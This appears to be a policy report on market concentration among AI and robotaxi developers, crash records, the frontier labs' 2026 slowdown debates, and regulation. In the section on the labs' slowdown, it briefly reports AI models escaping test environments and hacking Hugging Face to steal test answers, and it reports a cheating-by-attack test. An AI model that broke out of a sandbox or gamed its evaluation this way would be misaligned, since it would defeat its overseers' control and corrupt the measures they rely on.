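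Anthropic relied on more than one large backer from early on. Amazon had invested $8 billion by November 2024, and Google agreed to add $1 billion to its stake in January 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together promised up to $15 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Any of the three cloud companies would find it harder to dictate terms to Anthropic than Microsoft once found it with OpenAI. The money now flows mostly from Anthropic to the cloud companies, since it has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google alone.

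In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) questions whether this is support, arguing that large companies can pick winners and losers by controlling computing power, data, access to models and the products through which models reach customers. A supplier also learns a good deal about a lab's plans from the servers it needs. Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. Having more labs would then improve safety less than one might expect, because one flaw could affect them all.

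### What the competition authorities decided

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to revenue and varying degrees of influence over the labs' decisions, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. They warned that the deals could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change supplier, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that their rivals lack.

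The study described possible harms and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* treats it as a guide for lawsuits, because the partnerships tie the most promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. That argument assumes the labs could have got as far as they did without the money. Anthropic might have found other investors, but in 2023, when it had little revenue, it could hardly have paid for its own data centres.

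The CMA examined five deals and blocked none.

| Date | Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft and Mistral | Outside merger rules | Microsoft's stake gave it too little influence |
| September 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Within the rules, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger rules | Anthropic's British business was too small |
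| November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | Outside merger rules | Google lacked material influence |
| March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger rules | Microsoft had influence but not control |

The CMA treated the partnerships as less than ownership, which supports counting OpenAI and Anthropic as separate developers, at least if the count is based on legal control.

### New labs from famous researchers

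Well-known researchers have kept starting labs while other labs were closing. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company had raised more than $1 billion by November 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in its first round. Yann LeCun left Meta to work on models that reason about the physical world. William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, runs Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science.

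These sums are large for new companies but small for frontier AI development. $2 billion would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026. Several of the founders seem to accept this and are working on problems they think the leaders have neglected. None of their labs is among the leaders and followers that Goldstein and Salib name. SSI is hard to place because it has no models on sale to compare, having said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

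The same kinds of deals that removed the earlier labs could also remove the new ones. Mark Zuckerberg tried to make such a deal for SSI, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Axios wrote that the giants might end up buying promising start-ups that lack resources, bringing former employees' ideas back in-house.

Anthropic is the main reason not to dismiss these start-ups. Former OpenAI executives also founded Anthropic, and it reached the frontier with money from Google and Amazon. xAI got there with money from Musk. A new lab can evidently reach the frontier if a very rich backer decides early to fund it, but in late 2025 none of these start-ups had backing on that scale.

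### What a bust might do

All of this happened while money was plentiful. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like the railway crashes could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

According to Fortune (2026), America had three booms and busts in railway building between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5% of national output in the early 1870s. After the Panic of 1873, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised the bankrupt lines, and Kshirsagar traces the later concentration of railway ownership to this period. In AI, the likely buyers are already large. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports Wheeler's warning that three companies control two thirds of the computing power.

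A bust would also make mergers easier to defend. American courts may allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail, if nobody else would buy it and keep it running. A lab that had promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power could quickly come close to failing, and its main supplier might well be the only buyer with enough cash. Regulators who waited for the bankruptcy would have to choose between a merger and a closure. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets anyway.

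One objection is that the giants may not be the buyers. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom to the telecoms crash that followed the late-1990s fibre-optic build-out, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. The two forecasts partly concern different things, physical infrastructure for Nandlall and companies for Wheeler, so a crash could send data centres to the funds and research teams to the giants. Who gets the data centres would still affect the number of developers, because an infrastructure fund without its own model has good reason to rent to any lab that can pay.

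The largest companies might not be able to buy much either. Fortune notes that investors used to be reassured that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for their AI spending out of profits. That spending is now on course to exceed their cash from operations, so a crash would hurt them too, though unlike OpenAI and Anthropic they would still have profitable businesses to fall back on. Wheeler's forecast seems the more likely one for independent labs, but it depends on these companies wanting what is left. They might prefer to hire the researchers and let the rest go, as Google did with Character.AI.

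Open models would soften the effect. Kshirsagar suggests that they could outlast a crash, as railway track and optical fibre did, so newcomers could build on them without paying for the original training. Many firms would then keep access to existing capabilities, but open models would not fund the training of a new frontier model.

There is a separate dispute about whether regulators should act beforehand. Goldstein and Salib, who regard some market power as useful, warn that intervention could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. Corrigan uses the history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, to argue for more competition. The monopoly's profits paid for inventions such as the transistor, but AT&T held back others, including the answering machine, that might have hurt its business. After a 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its patents for free,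 follow-on innovation outside telecoms rose by about 15%. The example gives both sides some support, since there might have been fewer patents to release without the monopoly.

### The self-driving deals compared

Uber paid to hand over its self-driving unit, Lyft sold its own for $550 million, and GM found no acceptable outside investor for Cruise. In AI, Google paid $2.7 billion mainly to hire a few dozen people. AI buyers pay so much because they can use a researcher's knowledge in their next model straight away, while Cruise's software still needed years of testing and a regulator's trust. AI exits therefore tend to move effort to another developer, as Uber's did, rather than end it, as GM's did. According to the race models, a licence-and-hire deal should therefore reduce danger less than a closure like Cruise's. Partnerships in the two industries are more alike. Waymo relied on Uber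 for customers until it had enough of its own, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power until others offered it some. Both developers outgrew their exclusive arrangements, but Waymo could always fall back on Alphabet's money, while OpenAI has no parent company to pay its suppliers.

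## What the safety records show about rivalry

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will take fewer precautions. Forethought's case against a single Western project partly supports the opposite view, because companies that compete for trust may become more careful. Real accidents and safety decisions provide some evidence on whether crowded races lead firms to cut corners and whether careful firms outlast careless ones.

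### Uber's fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, explained what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

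The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software alternately labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each new label erased the record of her movements, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but the engineers had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

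The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failing to guard against their inattention, and traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier and had no dedicated safety manager.

The evidence that rivalry played a part comes from journalists, since none of these findings concerns competition. Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the driver, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. Uber's staff were also under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of the year and to impress senior executives.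 The race models predict that a developer far behind the leader and in a hurry will take the most risk. But a monopolist's engineers might also feel pressure to impress their executives.

When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, dozens of other companies were also testing, and none of them had killed one. Cruise's crash came five years later, when Waymo was its only serious rival in San Francisco and far fewer companies held permits. Two crashes, one with many competitors and one with few, cannot show that the number of competitors affects safety. Uber and Cruise were more alike as organisations than in the competition they faced, since investigators criticised the culture of both.

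Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash, and when it resumed, it again put two people in each car. The crash therefore made Uber more careful, at least in ways outsiders could see, even though the number of its rivals had not changed.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo has by far the largest safety record of any driverless developer. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

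Waymo calculates its own rate from the crashes it must report to federal regulators. For the human rate, it uses police records and traffic estimates for the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both rates count every crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human rate also needs correcting because people often do not report minor crashes. Federal researchers estimate that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would be about 73% lower than the human rate instead of 82%, which is still a large difference.

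The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would come closer to Waymo's record. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three per 270 million, which is too few for a precise comparison of fatal crashes. The comparison also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as illegally passing a school bus. Waymo produced the analysis itself, although it publishes data that outside researchers can check.

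The choice of comparison matters more here than any of these limits. Waymo's analysis compares its cars with human drivers, not with other developers' cars or with how its own cars would perform if Waymo had more rivals. Outsiders cannot easily run the same analysis on its competitors, because the 2021 federal reporting order requires developers to report crashes but not the miles they drive.

Waymo's record allows one rough comparison of safety before and after Cruise lost its permits in October 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2024), written by Waymo employees, covers the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which ran to that month. It found an injury-crash rate about 80% below the human rate. Over the whole 270 million miles, nearly all of which came later, the rate was 82% below. So there is no sign that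 Waymo became careless once its closest American rival had gone, or that competition with Cruise had made it careless before. The comparison is weak, though, because Waymo's cities, software and methods of analysis all changed in between.

### Whether careful firms outlast the others

If customers, investors and regulators reward caution, careful developers should survive more often. Five well-known cases do not fit that pattern neatly.

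| Developer | Safety record or reputation | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Kept developing until it sold the unit in December 2020 |
| Argo AI | Known for caution | Closed in October 2022 |
| Cruise | Dragged a pedestrian in 2023, then misled a regulator | GM paid for another 13 months |
| Tesla | Critics accuse it of overselling driver assistance | Now runs a small driverless service |
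| Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Leads the American market |

Argo's shutdown is evidence against the view that caution helps a developer succeed. Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign* described the company as giving more priority than its rivals to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Edward Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, said there that Argo "did things the right way" and was "kind of punished for it". He contrasted it with Tesla, which was still selling Full Self Driving, a product that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On the day of the Argo news, Reuters reported that the Justice Department had been investigating Tesla for more than a year over crashes involving Autopilot.

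But Niedermeyer explained the closure mainly by economics, not caution. He argued that Level 4 vehicles made most sense as shared fleets on limited routes, which would put fewer cars on the road and so cut carmakers' profits. The sensors on each test vehicle also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ford and Volkswagen would have had these reasons to quit even if Argo had been reckless. Argo's caution is also known only by reputation, because it never ran a driverless service large enough to produce a crash rate that could be compared with Waymo's.

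Owners' willingness to keep funding their developers explains the five outcomes better than safety does. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, while Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo. Long-term funding may also make a developer safer, since it allows years of testing before the driver is removed. If so, Waymo is careful partly because its funding was secure. A serious safety failure can hurt a firm, as Cruise's loss of its permits showed, but Argo's closure suggests that avoiding one gives little protection when owners stop funding.

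### Two studies with a comparison group

Nobody can test whether Uber would have kept two people in each car in 2018 if there had been fewer self-driving firms, but researchers in other fields have been able to compare similar work under more and less competitive pressure.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit each finished structure. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how well it fits the experimental data. It also records the dates when the team collected its data and deposited the structure, which show how long the team worked on it.

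Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. They then checked how many teams worked on it, how quickly those teams finished and how good their results were. The most promising proteins attracted more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures.

To test whether important proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at a second group of scientists, who worked in large publicly funded projects set up to solve many structures and had much less to gain from publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that the race itself was a cause. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

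Other scientists bear most of the harm from rushed protein structures, because the team that hurried has already received credit for publishing first. A frontier AI lab would likewise bear only part of the harm if its haste led to a disaster that affected everyone. Biologists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work, so publishing safety scores for AI models might not stop labs from hurrying while the largest rewards go to whoever is first. The comparison is limited, however, because a poor protein structure does not injure customers or bring in a regulator, and a lab that releases a dangerous model can lose both sales and staff.

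Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found a different result. From the late 1990s, American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' returns, but the new owners sold power at market prices, and some people feared they would neglect safety to save money.

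Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. If unplanned shutdowns fell by 30% at the first group and 20% at the second, for example, she would attribute only the difference to the sales. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety did not get worse on any of these measures after the sales, and it improved on some.

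Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because they spent less time shut down. The two results are consistent, because an owner loses revenue whenever a reactor stops and so has a financial reason to prevent faults.

Robotaxis resemble reactors in this way, since a developer that loses its permits loses all its fares. Both industries also have a regulator that can shut an operator down, and in nuclear power, government inspectors work permanently at each plant. Frontier AI had nothing like that in 2026. The reactor sales exposed owners to market prices, but they also put more reactors in the hands of a few specialist companies, which could apply lessons from one plant at the next. The better safety may have come from this consolidation as well as from competition,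 in which case it is evidence for fewer operators, not for more rivalry.

Taken together, the studies suggest that the effect of competition on safety depends on who bears the losses when haste causes harm. Competition lowered quality where the losses fell on other people, and did no visible harm where the firm itself lost money. A developer bears much of the loss from most robotaxi crashes, but it would bear only a small part of the loss from the accidents that AI researchers fear most.

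### How the AI labs came to talk about slowing down

The events of 2026 tested whether a few leading frontier AI developers can slow down together. In February, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

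Anthropic's is the clearest case in either industry of a developer citing its rivals as the reason for dropping a precaution. A company may find that explanation more comfortable than others, so it doesn't prove the motive. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have kept its promise without those rivals.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They had reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

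The AI workers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, including ways to verify that every company was complying, but they did not call for a slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

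*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives figures on who signed the letter. By the evening of 28 July, the signatories included 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff listed on LinkedIn. Employees of SpaceX's lab were notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The signatories know how their companies make decisions, so their account of the pressure deserves weight. But it is still a belief about the effects of rivalry, and it comes from people who chose to sign. Most of their colleagues did not sign, and nobody has recorded why.

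### OpenAI's pause and what its rivals did

OpenAI then slowed some of its work without waiting for anyone else. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

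Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

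It is unclear how much the pause cost OpenAI. The company described the cost and delays as great, but it had never published a release date for Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, compared with 47% at Anthropic. Most of those sales came from models that were already available, so the pause could still reduce revenue later. Over a few weeks, at least, a leading lab could slow part of its work without visibly losing customers.

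The safety benefit is just as hard to measure. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face episode, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which must have begun well before August, so the result does not show how much the extra weeks helped.

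OpenAI's reasons for pausing were mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, but that the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI had also committed in 2023, when the danger was still theoretical, to holding back a model that reached the Critical level, but it was already rewriting the framework that contained this commitment.

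Competition for staff may have encouraged the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four senior people in safety or related roles who had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in the article that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, rivalry made OpenAI more careful in this case, because its researchers could easily find work at a competitor they trusted more.

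Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first announcement, it published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models did not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards described there. Axios noted that neither lab was stopping.

The record does not support reading this as a careful firm exposed by a careless rival. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, as it believed, or it may have judged its own models too leniently. Its models had also reached systems they were not supposed to during testing, although Anthropic attributed this to internet access that staff had left on by accident. No outside body had measured both companies' safeguards on the same scale. There is also no evidence that Anthropic sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's pause.

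### Agreement without a common limit

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

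On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the labs to pace their development. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the heads of the other leading labs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

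Amodei's most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators permanent access to the labs, with desks, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this immediately and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. One lab's promise led a rival to match it almost at once, which is the kind of safety competition Forethought hopes for. But the promise was a small sacrifice compared with slowing a training run.

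Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments from easiest to hardest: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full slowdown or pause.

He also accepted that Chinese competition limits how much democracies can slow down. He argued that if American labs slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. BOFIT reported an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind, which would let the whole group give up only a few months of progress. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected even a slowdown that short, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

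David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. They did not publicly agree on any limit in the following weeks. Subscribers sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit gave the labs a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to be cautious about making such an agreement. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but they still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

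Agreeing in principle was evidently easier with only four leading labs, since four people could do it in a day on social media. But the labs did not set a shared limit within three months. Rivalry, the law, the government's opposition or honest disagreement about the danger might explain this, and all four were present at once.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the promise that the company weakened in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who usually want AI to develop faster.

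Anthropic had answered the charge about pausing in August by saying that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Amodei's September essay in effect answers the charge of racing by calling for a slowdown that rivals join. The signatories and the company therefore agree that Anthropic is in a race, but disagree about whether a lab that believes the race is dangerous should stay in it. A record of what the labs did cannot settle that disagreement.

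### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that a slowdown would help the leading labs by holding back their challengers. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company uses fear of a risk to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Its main objection is to restrictions on open models.

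Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related objection to the September proposals in response to Amodei's essay. He wrote that a handful of labs in one country would set the limits under a waiver from competition law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in July that giving everyone access to powerful AI would protect against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both men run companies that have trailed the leaders, so they would gain from rules that spare followers, while Amodei might gain from rules that also restrict followers.

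Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller ones (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of those proposals exempt companies whose revenue or training costs fall below a threshold. According to the post archived by The Code, Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models but not those catching up. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the amount of computing it needs, not regulation.

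Whether the objection holds depends on how the limit works. Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. In practice, it would probably slow down as it got closer, because it would have less of the leader's work left to copy. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the follower takes twice as long to reach the leader's present position, but the leader moves as far ahead in that time as it would have without the rule, so the ranking stays the same.

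Fixed compliance costs also leave room for fewer firms in the free-entry formula. A secure data centre or an office full of outside evaluators costs much the same whether a lab has 200 employees or 5,000. Monitoring that takes 20% of the computing power it covers does not favour large labs, because its cost is proportional to a lab's size.

Amodei's version would weaken the leaders' position, which is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, but it would bring more labs close to the frontier. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a race is most dangerous when two strong teams are nearly level. A slowdown that exempted followers could therefore produce such a race unless the limit applied to them once they caught up. Each lab that caught up would also have to accept the limit, including labs in China and labs whose owners had opposed it from the start.

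## How regulation reaches a few developers or many

Any limit on AI developers needs a regulator that can enforce it. California's DMV has supervised self-driving firms since 2014. Dozens were testing at first, and one now provides nearly all the rides, so the DMV's record offers some evidence about how regulation changes as an industry shrinks.

### California's vehicle regulator

Until April 2026, California's DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. By the State Assembly's count, the DMV acted against two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. It could not order a company to shrink its fleet, so Cruise acted voluntarily when it halved its fleet in August 2023.

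A regulator whose only penalty is severe will tend to let small failures pass, because closing a service is out of proportion to a stalled car. Companies also did not have to report stalled cars, so the DMV learned of them from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

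The rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 address both problems. Companies must now report stalled cars and system failures. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also cut a company's operating hours or require a person in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it fixed the problem.

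The rules also make it harder to get a permit. Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles for a heavy truck and 50,000 for a light vehicle. A company must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to operate. The law firm Covington's guide *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Seven kinds of change, such as operating on new days, require a permit modification, which means more test miles and paperwork.

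A small firm can meet the mileage requirement, since ten cars driving 200 miles a day each would finish a 50,000-mile stage in 25 days. The safety case may be a larger burden, because a firm with ten cars has to write nearly as much as a firm with 4,000. The DMV must also find that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing deployment. The rules don't define that phrase, which gives the DMV a lot of discretion, and a company with experienced lawyers is better placed to deal with that.

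### The freeway ban on Waymo

On 18 May 2026, three weeks after the rules were adopted, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides and reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators in a recall report. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. Then on 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

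On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways until the company shows that it has solved the problem of their entering construction zones. A DMV spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier fixes had not kept them out of those zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the order does not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

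The order ended all paid driverless freeway rides in California because Waymo was the only company with an active permit to charge for driverless rides, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*. With five similar firms, passengers could have switched to another, and the DMV could have checked whether the other firms' cars avoided construction zones.

The ban left Waymo's city service running. A full suspension would have ended about 51,000 rides a day in California, at September's rate. Human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, according to Waymo's figures, so if those passengers had gone back to human drivers, the suspension might have caused more injuries than it prevented. The DMV faced less of this problem when it suspended Cruise in 2023, because Waymo was still operating in San Francisco. Milder penalties are therefore especially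 useful when one firm dominates.

### Pony.ai's move to China

In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California, after a rounding error in the software switched off the driving system. The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit the next month. It later also stopped Pony.ai from testing with safety drivers because of concerns about the records of three of its 71 drivers, according to The Robot Report.

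The DMV let Pony.ai resume testing with safety drivers in late 2022, but the company has since moved its operations to China. It had 1,975 robotaxis by 30 June 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's (2026) report on its quarterly results. That fleet is half the size of Waymo's, and California has no authority over how Pony.ai runs it.

The dates do not prove that the DMV caused Pony.ai to leave. The company had a large home market, and a January 2025 federal rule bars Chinese automated-driving software from new cars sold in the United States, starting with 2027 models. Pony.ai still faced regulation after leaving, since the Chinese authorities halted new robotaxi permits after Baidu's failure in Wuhan.

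A robotaxi that has moved from California to Guangzhou can no longer injure people in California, but an AI model trained abroad can still reach them over the internet. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit AI development because hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries take part, the research is public and anyone can buy computing power. This is a strong objection to regulating AI research in general, but a weaker one to regulating the most capable models, because only a few firms can afford to train them and most of those firms are American. It would weaken further if rising costs drove more developers out.

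### Which AI developers the rules cover

Laws state compute thresholds in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer makes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

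The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or less than two days of its spending in the third quarter of 2026. Losing access to the European market is therefore probably a bigger threat than the fine. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

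California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same revenue threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such laws.

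| Rule | Developers it covers | Probable number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Ten or more |
| SB 53, main duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | About five to eight |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | About five to eight |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | About five to eight |

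These numbers are rough estimates because developers rarely publish how much computation they use in training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX almost certainly meet California's test, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba may.

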